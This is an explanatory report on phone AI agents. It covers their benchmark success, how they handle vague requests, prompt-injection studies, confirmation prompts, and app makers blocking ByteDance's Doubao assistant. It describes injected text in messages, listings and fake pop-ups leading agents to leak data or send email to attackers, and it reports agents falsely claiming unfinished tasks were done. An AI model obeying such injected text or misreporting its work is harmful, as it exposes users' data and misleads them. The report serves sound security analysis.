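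When the agent signals that it has finished, another check compares the request with the current screen and the last screen from every other app it used. If this check can't run, Coati reports the task as unverified. In an earlier version, two checks timed out and the agent reported both tasks as done.

The team compared Coati with three open-source agents on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks. Every agent used Gemini 3.8 Flash:

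| Agent | Success rate | False share of "done" reports | Seconds per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coati | 86.5% | 5.4% | 172 | 154,000 |
| Artemis | 77.6% | not reported | 209 | not reported |
| FinalRun | 59.9% | 14.5% | 224 | 177,000 |
| Midscene | 59.1% | 7.5% | 179 | 222,000 |

(Tokens are the small pieces of text or image data that a model processes, and model companies usually charge by the token. The Coati and Artemis figures are averages over three trials, and the others come from one.)

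The share of completion reports that are false can be misleading, because an agent that gives up more often makes fewer reports. Coati falsely reported completion in 16 of its 348 attempts, or about 5%. If Midscene reported completion on every task it solved, its 7.5% share of false reports corresponds to about six in 116 attempts, also about 5%. Midscene therefore seems to have falsely reported completion about as often as Coati, although it failed far more tasks. By the same calculation, FinalRun falsely reported completion in about 10% of attempts.

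The step limit also favoured Coati. AndroidWorld allows about ten steps for a simple task, whereas the released versions of the other agents allow up to about 120. Ying and colleagues found that most of the other agents' failures came from running out of steps. The comparison therefore shows which agent does best under a tight limit, and the others might close some of the gap if they had more steps.

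Coati's remaining false completions occurred when the screen did not show that the task had failed. In two of three trials, it failed to take a photo because the camera's shutter button did not respond to its taps. The task still passed the check because the camera's viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. In another task, Coati tapped the end of the brightness slider. The slider looked full, but the setting was slightly below the maximum. An agent can catch such errors only by looking elsewhere, such as in the photo gallery.

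Finding an error does not always lead to a correction either. Minitap, an agent by Favreau and colleagues, reads text back from the screen after typing it. In 387 such checks, it found 14 mismatches and then entered the text correctly in only two of those cases. Removing this check barely changed the success rate. Removing the final check of the whole task lowered the rate by 3.3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

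Splitting the work among several models helped much more. Minitap uses separate models to plan, track sub-goals, read the screen, choose actions and carry them out. When one model did all of this, the success rate on 90 of the AndroidWorld tasks fell from 79.4% to 53.3%.

### Time and cost

Coati took almost three minutes per AndroidWorld attempt. Minitap's first version took about 281 seconds per task. The single-model version took 137 seconds, but its success rate was 41.7% instead of 79.4%.

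The model calls for the first version of Minitap cost $1.32 per task. Favreau and colleagues tried to save money by using a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Using it for everything except choosing actions cut the cost to $1.12 without lowering the success rate. Using it to choose actions as well cut the cost to $0.32, but the success rate dropped to 10%.

Costs also depend heavily on the model and the type of input. At mid-2025 prices, successful DailyDroid runs cost less than one cent on average with o4-mini and text input, and $2.46 with GPT-4o and screenshots.

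Ying and colleagues made Coati faster by letting a small model handle simple steps and calling the large one only when necessary. Across seven everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or creating a contact, the median time fell from 64 to 39 seconds. Many people could set an alarm faster than that by hand, so the benefit for short tasks is mainly hands-free use.

The savings were larger for repetitive work. When Coati had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app, the large model planned the action once and the harness repeated it down the list. The average time fell from 210 to 63 seconds, and token use fell from 245,000 to 39,000. All five attempts succeeded, compared with four out of five when the large model handled every item.

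Coati can also store routes through an app in memory. In an app that was new to it, it needed about 18 or 19 steps and 190 seconds to find a page four menus deep. After one successful attempt, it needed six or seven steps and a median of 77 seconds. The memory still helped after an update moved the entry points, when Coati took six steps instead of 13 to 15. This could help users whose apps update automatically, but the team tested only one such update, in a small app they wrote themselves. In an app already familiar to the model, the memory made no difference.

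### Why the same tasks keep failing

Coati solved more tasks in all three trials than its average alone would predict, because its failures cluster in particular tasks. Artemis and the first version of Minitap show the same pattern:

| Agent | Runs per task | Average success | Solved in every run | Expected if every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis | 3 | 77.6% | 69.8% | 47% |
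| Minitap, first version | 2 | 83.2% | 75.9% | 69% |
| Coati | 3 | 86.5% | 81.9% | 65% |
| Minitap, final version | 3 | 98.0% | 94.0% | 94% |

The final version of Minitap is the exception. Its seven failures were all on different tasks, as would be expected if they were due to chance. Its developers had improved it on the same 116 tasks with different names and dates, so they could fix the ones that kept failing. They could not do this for the apps on a user's phone, so some tasks there probably still fail repeatedly.

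Because failures cluster on certain tasks, an agent is more predictable for a user than its average success rate suggests. Coati solved 95 tasks in all three trials and about 100 in an average trial. On the other 21 tasks, it succeeded only about a quarter of the time. A task that succeeded in one trial therefore very likely succeeded in all three. A user can try an errand once under supervision, and if it works, the agent will probably manage it again.

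Real use is likely to be somewhat less predictable than this, because Coati was given the same names, dates and amounts in each trial, but the items and prices in a weekly shop change every time. Minitap's trials used new details for each run, so its result is a better guide to repeated errands, at least on these 116 tasks.

Persistent failures often come from one awkward part of the interface. *PreAct* (2026) reports that three AndroidWorld tasks failed in all five repetitions with both Claude and Gemini. Drawing in the browser failed because the canvas was missing from the accessibility tree, setting the brightness to maximum failed because the slider did not respond to scrolling, and turning on Wi-Fi failed because the status bar gave out-of-date information. Coati, which uses a different harness, also failed one of the brightness tasks in all three trials.

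Park and colleagues found a similar pattern within tasks. Failures across their six models tended to peak at particular stages instead of spreading evenly over the run. A long task made of easy steps may therefore be more likely to succeed than a short one that depends on a difficult slider, although the formula p^N treats every step as equally risky.

A software change can sometimes eliminate such a failure. In an earlier trial, Coati failed 32 tasks. It stopped too early in 14, and in ten it ran out of steps after mistaking a newly opened app for a blank screen. The team changed the rule for stopping, made Coati wait for apps to load and improved how it set sliders. These changes let Coati complete nine of the failed tasks without a better model.

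Users can't make such changes themselves, but they may be able to switch agents. FinalRun or Midscene solved seven tasks that Coati failed in at least two of its three trials, even though both had much lower average success rates.

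## Tests with incomplete requests and with malicious text on the screen

An agent can press every button correctly and still do the wrong thing if the user leaves out a detail and the agent fills it in wrongly, or if the agent follows an instruction that a stranger has put on the screen. Most phone benchmarks don't test for either problem, because their requests are complete and nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

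Incomplete requests are common. *MVISU-Bench* (2025) collected requests for phone agents through questionnaires handed out in universities, stations and shopping malls. About 20% of the requests were vague, and another 17% needed some interaction with the user.

### Four levels of clarity

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested how agents cope as requests become less clear. The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The request can come at four levels:

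- **Detailed:** it gives the full order and the steps to take in the app.
- **Standard:** it gives the full order but not the steps.
- **Incomplete:** it asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal and leaves out the drink.
- **Ambiguous:** it asks only for a hamburger meal.

At the last two levels, the agent needs to question a simulated user, who knows the full order but reveals a detail only when asked. Kong and colleagues similarly left some of the MobileWorld tasks incomplete, for instance by replacing an email address with the name "Kevin".

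AmbiBench also makes the details missing from a request differ from the app's defaults, so an agent that accepts a default, such as an ordinary Coke with ice, fails. This rules out most lucky guesses. But real users often want the default, so guessing would work more often in practice than in this benchmark.

The team tested seven combinations of model and harness in live apps, with a limit of 25 steps:

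| Agent | Can it ask? | Success rate, all levels | Missing details obtained by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash) | Yes | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM (9B) | No | 35.4% | – |
| Fairy (GPT-4o and UI-TARS) | Yes | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS (7B) | Yes | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 (GPT-4o) | No | 20.4% | – |
| AppAgent (GPT-4o) | No | 10.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Yes | 10.0% | 2.4% |

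AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed requests but none with ambiguous ones. The better version of Fairy, a harness that lets the model ask the user questions, did worse than AutoGLM on detailed requests but better on incomplete ones, completing 26.2% of them.

When a request lacked information, Fairy and UI-TARS sometimes asked for it. AutoGLM and Qwen3-VL guessed and kept tapping, although Qwen3-VL could have asked. Mobile-Agent-v2 tended to stop early. Guessing often got part of the order right.

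Sun and colleagues then repeated the incomplete requests that Fairy had carried out successfully, this time without letting it ask questions. It failed all of them. This is unsurprising, because the right answers were never the defaults, but it confirms that Fairy had succeeded by asking.

The benchmark also penalises bad questions, such as those that ask for something the user has already said, ask for a choice without giving the options, or ask whether to press a button. Most of the questions from UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL were acceptable by these rules, but both models asked too few.

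### Inferring what the user wants

These are old or small models, but newer ones have the same weakness even when they can look up the user's habits. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, gave 11 models a record of a fictional user's past activity on a simulated Android phone. Of the 192 tasks, 42 have clear instructions and 86 depend on the user's preferences, such as ordering lunch for someone who dislikes spicy food. These are the results for four of the models:

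| Model | Clear requests | Requests that depend on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 48% | 14% |

Claude failed 48 of the preference tasks. In 32 of these it asked too few questions, in 13 it satisfied only some of the preferences, and in two it had trouble operating the app. Asking more questions isn't enough by itself, since Seed asked about twice as many as Claude and did worse.

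The other 64 tasks contain no request. The agent has to decide from the time, the place and the user's routine whether to act, suggest something or do nothing. Claude failed 20 of these tasks, and in 12 of those failures it acted when it should have done nothing.

*iPrefBench* separates the details an agent can find in the user's history from those only the user knows. If someone says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of people. The benchmark has 130 such tasks on a simulated iPhone, although the agent can complete some of them without asking anything.

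Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, compared with 11% to 26% for the other models.

Sometimes the agent doesn't recognise that there is a choice to make. One agent was asked to book a round trip but given no dates, and it left the dates that the app had filled in. Having more of the user's history can also lead an agent to ask for fewer details. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the user's past activity, it got better at inferring preferences, but the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 34% to 21%. In some of its reasoning, it considered asking but then settled on a guess based on past behaviour, which may explain the drop.

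### "Order my usual" and the cost of asking

Suppose a user tells the agent to "order my usual", and the last 20 orders in the food-delivery app are 12 chicken burritos and eight vegetable curries. If the burritos were all weekday lunches and the curries all Friday dinners, the agent can probably tell from the time of the request which one the user means. Without such a pattern, choosing the burrito will be wrong about 40% of the time.

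Whether to ask depends on three things: the probability p that the agent's best guess is right, the cost W of a wrong order, and the cost Q of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × W > Q, or equivalently p < 1 − Q/W.

If a wrong meal costs the user $15 and answering a question takes 30 cents' worth of attention, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. Guessing "burrito" would cost $6 on average. If the agent only fills the cart and the user checks it before paying, a mistake might cost $1 to fix, and the threshold falls to 70%. For background music, a wrong guess may bother the user less than a question would, so the agent should play something without asking.

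iPrefBench provides a rough measure of this trade-off. Its team added a phase in which the agent had to look for missing details and ask about them before starting. With Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and the share of necessary details it asked for rose from 26% to 85%. But the number of unnecessary questions rose from about 19 to about 130, or one per task.

About 180 extra questions led to 19 more completed tasks, or between nine and ten questions per additional task. At 30 cents a question, each extra success costs just under $3, not counting any time spent waiting for the user to reply. That is worth paying to avoid a wrong $15 meal, but not to avoid a slightly wrong alarm. An agent that asks equally often about everything will therefore annoy people on small errands, and they may start answering without reading.

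### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text placed in content the agent reads and intended to make the agent act against the user's wishes. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and has no fully reliable way to tell which text to follow. If a stranger sends a message asking for a private document, an agent may treat the request as the next step of its task, whereas a person would probably wonder who sent it.

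Attackers can send malicious text directly to the user in an email, text message or calendar invitation, or publish it in a product listing, review or social post and wait for agents to read it. They can also show fake notifications and pop-ups while the agent is working. Accidental pop-ups only interrupt a task, whereas attackers use these to steer the agent towards a particular harm, such as revealing private data or approving a payment.

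Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, tested six models on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. In each one, the user makes a harmless request and the agent meets malicious text while carrying it out. A program checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address, and a language model judges the unclear cases. Partly completed attacks count as successes, and runs that never reach the malicious text are left out:

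| Model | Runs that reached the text | Attack succeeded | Agent resisted and finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 (32B) | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI (8B) | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The two small specialised models had the lowest attack success rates, but they also failed most often before reaching the malicious text. The runs that did reach it may be the easier ones, so the lower rates are weak evidence that these models resist attacks better.

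Every task contained an attack, so these rates don't mean that attackers would take over half of a user's errands. There are no figures here for how often phone users encounter attacks. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

For every model, malicious text succeeded least often when it appeared in the results of connected tools. This is an advantage of connected tools over reading screens, though it doesn't make them safe. For most models, the most successful attacks included ones that disrupted the user's work or made the agent write false information or disclose private data. The team suggests that such instructions look much like ordinary work.

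The attacks also seemed to work partly because the agents were struggling with the tasks. Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the 142 tasks without malicious text and 58 with it, but most of the runs that attackers took over were on tasks it had also failed without the text. An agent may find a stranger's clear instruction easy to follow when its real task is hard. The same could happen with an incomplete request if the agent searches the screen for a missing detail and finds one that a stranger has supplied, but the study didn't test this.

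### Fake pop-ups and attacks in commercial apps

In 75 of the 110 cases in *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), a pop-up window or fake text-message notification interrupts the task. The rest involve harmful requests from the user or sensitive data already on the phone, so the overall results do not measure prompt injection alone.

Attacks succeeded in 16% of cases with GPT-5, 40% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, excluding runs that failed for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, so a model can be both more capable and harder to mislead. Pop-ups and notifications were the most effective type of attack overall. However, the test needed a helper app on the phone to display them, and a stranger usually can't install one but can much more easily send an ordinary text message.

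*MIRAGE* (2026) used 1,111 samples to test attacks delivered through user-generated content. All five agents were vulnerable, and how often the attacks succeeded depended more on the app and the attacker's goal than on the model. Apps that show many posts or listings from strangers, such as Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, were riskier than WhatsApp or Spotify. Users can therefore reduce the risk somewhat by limiting which apps the agent can operate.

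Real attackers can also adapt to the agent they target. *MobileProbe* (2026) adapts its attacks to what the agent does during a run, and warns that tests with fixed attack points may underestimate the risk for lightweight models on phones.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is an instruction telling the model not to trust what it reads on the screen. MobileWorldSafety tested this, along with a stronger version that also scans for malicious text and checks each action before the harness executes it:

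| Model and defence | Attack succeeded | Tasks completed safely | Resisted but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 51.6% | 58 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction | 37.0% | 60 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction, scan and checks | 35.7% | 57 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 57.9% | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instruction | 41.5% | 53 | 19 |

The instruction prevented many attacks, but many of those runs then stalled. With Qwen3.5, only two more tasks ended as the user wanted. A stalled task is still much better than a leaked document. The scan and checks added almost no benefit, apparently because the scanner was best at catching blatant commands, while many of the attacks looked like normal app content.

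All of these runs contained an attack, so they don't show how often the defences would block a harmless task. That rate matters to users because most of their tasks are presumably harmless.

Adding reasoning or self-review had mixed effects. Gemini 3 Flash followed attacks more often with reasoning on (57.9%) than off (51.2%). In GhostEI-Bench, having GPT-4o review its own actions reduced successful attacks from 55% to 49% and slightly increased the number of tasks it completed. Adding explicit reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro left the rate of successful attacks at 40%, and the agent completed ten fewer tasks.

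### How much confirmation helps

If the agent must get approval before it sends, buys or deletes anything, the user has a chance to stop an attack or a wrong guess. *PhoneHarness* (2026) sorts its safety tasks into those the agent may do directly, those it must confirm first and those it should never do by itself. It also checks whether the agent acted before the user answered, because a request for approval is useless if the agent has already sent the message.

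Confirmation only helps if people notice what is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or reject actions proposed by an agent handling email, documents and purchases. Half of the 960 proposals broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
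|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With an ordinary confirmation prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Often, nothing in the prompt looked wrong. In one scenario, the user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor, but malicious text leads the agent to put the raw invoice data in the file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

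Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also took twice as long as with the short description and rejected legitimate requests more often.

Attacks on Qwen3.5 succeeded 51.6% of the time without defences. If every one of those harmful actions triggered a confirmation prompt, and users approved them as often as the volunteers did, the rate would fall to about 28% with a short description and 12% with the best display. This estimate is rough because MobileWorldSafety did not test confirmation, and its attacks may be easier or harder to spot than those in the approval study.

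In everyday use, people might do worse than the volunteers, who saw unsafe requests half the time. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless grocery orders is likely to press "Approve" on the next one without much thought. Needless clarifying questions would strengthen this habit.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising agents on manipulative interfaces could narrow people's attention and reduce their control. It concludes that confirmations and takeovers are not enough by themselves. In some runs, agents overlooked abusive data-collection terms and left them selected. A prompt at the payment step would come too late to prevent this and might not mention the terms.

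Asking the user to approve actions doesn't prevent every harm. If a malicious listing makes the agent report a false price, the user has no action to approve and may then make a bad purchase themselves.

An automatic check can catch some of what people miss. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's restrictions. They tested it with two small models, each attacked in 120 runs. The monitor reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the monitor, each model completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

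That is a far better trade-off than the phone defences achieved, but the monitored agents worked through programmed tools, which gave the monitor a record of every step. When the records were incomplete, blocking everything uncertain reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. A phone agent that reads a number in one app and types it into another may leave a similarly incomplete record, so this kind of protection would probably be easier to build for connectors than for screen automation.

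## Cases in which apps and operating systems limited the assistant's access

An agent that reads the screen correctly and ignores malicious text can still fail if the app or the phone's operating system blocks its actions. The clearest case is a phone sold in China whose assistant could operate other companies' apps until many of those companies blocked it.

### The first Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched a phone assistant based on its chatbot, Doubao. It came on a prototype phone, the Nubia M153, which ByteDance developed with the phone maker ZTE. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) describes an official video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. The assistant could operate apps including Taobao and JD.com for shopping, Dianping for restaurants and Trip.com for travel. The phone cost 3,499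 yuan (about $500) and sold out.

The assistant could do all this because it was part of the operating system. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, compares its access to a master key, since it could see everything on the screen and tap as if it were the user. A phone maker can grant this access without asking the companies whose apps are on the phone. According to Caixin Global, most of the phone makers that ByteDance approached declined to grant it because of concerns about competition and data security.

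Problems started within days. Some owners could not log in to WeChat, or found that it closed unexpectedly. Taobao showed them verification puzzles, the payment app Alipay restricted access, and games logged them out. Losing WeChat is especially serious in China, where people use it for messages, payments and bookings, and few would give it up to use an assistant.

The companies disagreed about what had happened. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and the phone might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. This is plausible because such controls commonly look for simulated taps and unusual devices, but no public evidence settles the question. Banks objected that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. ByteDance replied that the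 assistant acted only on explicit commands.

Some users were also worried. In a widely shared video, since removed, an owner found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. The video suggests that an assistant that reads the screen can expose private information outside the app where the user expected it to stay. It doesn't show whether ByteDance kept the balance or trained a model on it.

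ByteDance first stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. It then limited what the assistant could do in financial and gaming apps, ruling out financial transactions, competitive play and collecting points in games. Although nothing suggests that the model had become less capable, the assistant had lost some of its most useful functions within three weeks, so a success rate measured on launch day would soon have been out of date.

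### The second phone and its permission rules

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and Nubia's NaviX Ultra, the first phone to include it, went on sale two days later. Ma (2026) reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that ByteDance offered phone operation only as a beta feature. The consumer version uses connectors where an app provides them and otherwise simulates taps.

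ByteDance also published rules for those taps, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP):

1. For the first 30 days, the assistant does not operate other companies' apps through screen automation.
2. During this period, a company can refuse access to its whole app or only to certain pages and actions. It can also forbid just screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*.
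3. After 30 days, ByteDance gradually opens the remaining apps to the assistant, depending on the risk.
4. Companies can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

ByteDance therefore treats silence as consent once the 30 days are over. Many companies did respond. On 14 October, when the period ended, news outlets counted between 151 and 155 apps on the refusal list. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gives this breakdown of the 155:

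| Company, with affiliates | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Kuaishou (short videos) |
| Meituan | 11 | Meituan (food delivery and local services) |
| Ezviz | 7 | Smart-home apps |
| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Rednote, DeepSeek, Kimi, several banks |

People can still use these apps by hand on the phone. The assistant's abilities in other apps are less clear. 钛媒体's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？*, an analysis on a Chinese technology site, concludes from users' accounts that the assistant works dependably in ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps and in a few others, such as the travel app Ctrip and the ride-hailing app Caocao. One user had it compare prices and fill a cart on JD.com, then took over to pay. These are a few people's experiences from the first weeks, and more apps may have allowed the assistant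 since.

Refusals limit what a better model can achieve. The share of a user's errands that the assistant completes is the share in apps it may operate multiplied by its success rate in those apps. If half the errands are in permitted apps and the assistant succeeds 92% of the time there, it completes 46% of the total. Raising its success rate to 99% would add only 3.5 percentage points, but gaining access to apps that account for another tenth of the errands would add about nine.

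An app may restrict a phone that has an assistant even when the assistant is inactive. From 24 September, Tencent's game Honor of Kings showed device warnings to NaviX Ultra owners who tried to play and logged them out. Some also received short bans. ByteDance said its assistant had performed no operations in the game. A technology blogger suggested to 钛媒体 that the game's security software had detected the phone's ability to read the screen and automate taps, but nobody has confirmed the cause. By 2 October many owners could play again, though Tencent still refuses to let the assistant play for them.

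SAEP is ByteDance's own set of rules and does not legally bind other companies. In March 2026, Sacks reported that industry contacts in Beijing believed regulators were watching how people used the first phone before deciding whether to intervene. Meanwhile, companies have been making their own agreements. The coffee chain Luckin, for example, lets Alibaba's assistant Qwen place orders through a programming interface. A product manager interviewed by 钛媒体 said that Tencent would rather work with phone makers through an agent-to-agent protocol than let an outside assistant operate WeChat's screens. Under such a protocol, one company's agent passes a request to another's.

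### What Android and iOS allow ordinary apps to do

Most companies that make assistants have no partnership with a phone maker, so their assistants have to work as ordinary apps, with only the access that Android or iOS gives any app.

On Android, assistants control other apps mainly through the accessibility permission, which Google created for screen readers and other tools that help people with disabilities use a phone. Once the user turns it on, an app can read the accessibility tree of other apps and press their buttons, as Coati does.

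Accessibility permission is hard to limit to a single task. Sacks describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions without notifying users and could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off when the task was finished, but others turned it on to hail a ride and then left it on.

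Google restricts the accessibility permission for apps in its Play store. Developers must declare why they need it and, unless the app is a disability tool, explain its use and get the user's consent. In October 2025, Google announced a rule against using the permission to plan and carry out actions autonomously, which is what a phone agent does. People can install Android apps from elsewhere, and assistants that are part of the operating system don't depend on the store, so the rule mainly hurts independent developers who want to reach ordinary users.

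App makers can block an agent's view of a screen by marking it as secure. Android then leaves the screen out of screenshots, and the agent receives a blank image. App makers can also hide individual elements from any service that hasn't declared itself a tool for people with disabilities. The elements an agent can still read often lack useful labels. On a secure screen with unlabelled controls, the agent has neither a picture nor usable text, and its best option is to ask the user to take over.

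App makers can't block every service that uses the accessibility permission, because blind users depend on it. An AI engineer interviewed by 钛媒体 described this as a dilemma for companies, which also want to stop outside agents.

The iPhone is more restrictive. iOS isolates each app, so an ordinary app can't read another app's accessibility tree or press its buttons, even if the user agrees. It can record the screen when the user starts a recording, but it can't act on what it records. The higher iPhone scores reported by Jang and colleagues therefore depended on a developer tool and a connected Mac.

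### Connectors and the work they require

Connectors avoid many of these problems because the app's developer decides what an assistant may do. On Android, the developer writes an AppFunction and marks it so that the system can find it. The model reads a description of what the function does, what information it needs and what it returns.

Apple's App Intents work in a similar way. The developer programs an action and its inputs, and describes the items it deals with, such as notes or orders, so that Siri can identify the one the user means. Apple decides which categories of action Siri can handle in natural language.

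A grocery app would need functions for finding a product, adding it to the cart, choosing a delivery slot and paying, and perhaps another for repeating last week's order. The developer also has to handle expired logins and out-of-stock products, and keep the functions working as the service changes. This is a lot of work, and the company may not want assistants in its app at all.

In return, function calls make the errand shorter and easier to check. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes an errand of eight taps about 85% of the time. If the same errand takes three function calls, each as reliable as a tap, the agent completes it about 94% of the time. Function calls also keep working after a screen is redesigned, as long as the developer keeps the function the same.

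In October 2026, two days before ByteDance published its refusal list, StepFun released an early version of the STEPX Neo, a phone whose assistant relies entirely on connectors and doesn't read the screen or simulate taps. 钛媒体 reports that nearly 100 companies cooperate with StepFun, including Alipay, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, all of which refused Doubao's screen automation. But these companies decide what the assistant can do. Meituan opened its errand service but not food delivery. WeChat is not among the partners.

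To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose connectors cover 30 of a user's 100 errands and work 98% of the time, while screen automation can attempt 60 and works 85% of the time. The connectors complete about 29 errands and fail on fewer than one. Screen automation completes 51 but fails on nine, and in some of those failures the assistant may report an unfinished errand as done or place the wrong order. An assistant that uses connectors where they exist and screen automation elsewhere can complete more errands than either method alone, if app makers allow both.

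### The arguments over access

ByteDance's list doesn't give the companies' reasons for refusing. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests several, which vary by type of app. An assistant in a messaging app could expose private conversations, including messages from people who never agreed to its use. In a shopping app, it could place a mistaken order, and it may be unclear who should pay. Banks have strict requirements for identifying customers, and game companies need to stop players from cheating with automation.

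The prompt-injection tests in MobileWorldSafety suggest that the security concerns are serious. A bank has good reason to worry about an agent that can read a stranger's message and then operate the customer's account.

Under SAEP, a shop could forbid payments and still let the assistant search for products, but the listed companies chose not to let it operate their apps at all. Security doesn't obviously explain a complete refusal. The companies may not trust a competitor to enforce narrower limits, or they may also have commercial reasons.

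The main commercial reason for limiting an assistant's access is probably advertising. A market analyst interviewed by 钛媒体 gave the example of a hotel booking in WeChat. A person booking by hand sees advertising space on every screen. If an assistant makes the booking, Tencent may still earn payment fees and commission, but it loses the advertising revenue. The threat to advertising is greater when the user says only "buy me some headphones" and the assistant chooses the shop, because sellers then have less reason to pay for a high position in an app's search results.

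ByteDance's defenders see the refusals as an attempt to protect that income. They argue that users should be able to delegate anything they could do by hand in their own accounts. They can also point out that Alibaba refuses to let Doubao operate Taobao while its own assistant, Qwen, can order from Taobao's rapid-delivery service. DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps that compete with Doubao, also refused.

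StepFun's agreements with Alipay and Meituan complicate this argument, because the two companies would have had little reason to work with StepFun if they only wanted to keep rival assistants out. They seem to object more to losing control of what an assistant does than to its presence. But control helps a company both prevent fraud and protect its income, so the agreements can't show which matters more. ByteDance has commercial interests too, since a phone assistant could make it the default starting point for purchases and give it valuable data about how people use other companies' apps.

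A similar dispute arose in the US between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. According to 钛媒体, the court accepted that the assistant was acting for the user, but left Amazon free to block access under its terms of service. If other courts agree, a user's consent won't be enough to give an assistant access to an app.

Better identification of agents might settle part of the disagreement. Six US banks have jointly proposed that agents operating financial accounts identify themselves and have explicit authorisation. A bank that knows it is dealing with an agent could let it check a balance but require the customer to approve a transfer. Identification would address the banks' complaint that they can't tell an agent from a customer, but not the problem of lost advertising.

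### The European Union's order to Google

The European Union is trying to open phones to competing assistants through the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for the largest technology companies. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give other AI services access to 11 Android features on the same terms as its own. The order covers phones from all manufacturers that use Google's Android, and Google can't charge for access.

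Two of the features, AppFunctions and Computer Control, affect how an assistant can access an app. Computer Control is Android's system for screen automation. It opens an app in a separate virtual window so that the assistant can work while the user does something else. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google currently reserves Computer Control for its own services, such as Gemini. A competing assistant with access to Computer Control would no longer need the accessibility permission.

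The Commission has set these deadlines:

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features in Android 18, with one exception |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

Google may require assistants to be certified as meeting privacy and security standards before they can use five sensitive features, including AppFunctions and screen automation. Each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants.

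Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises this arrangement because it gives Google a large role in deciding which competitors qualify. Google approves the independent certifiers and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has evidence of serious harm to users. Some criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of agents, which is hard to test objectively. The Commission had rejected this kind of discretion in an earlier decision about Apple.

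Some kind of check still seems sensible because agents have often followed malicious instructions in tests. Whether this one is fair will depend largely on the terms Google publishes in 2027.

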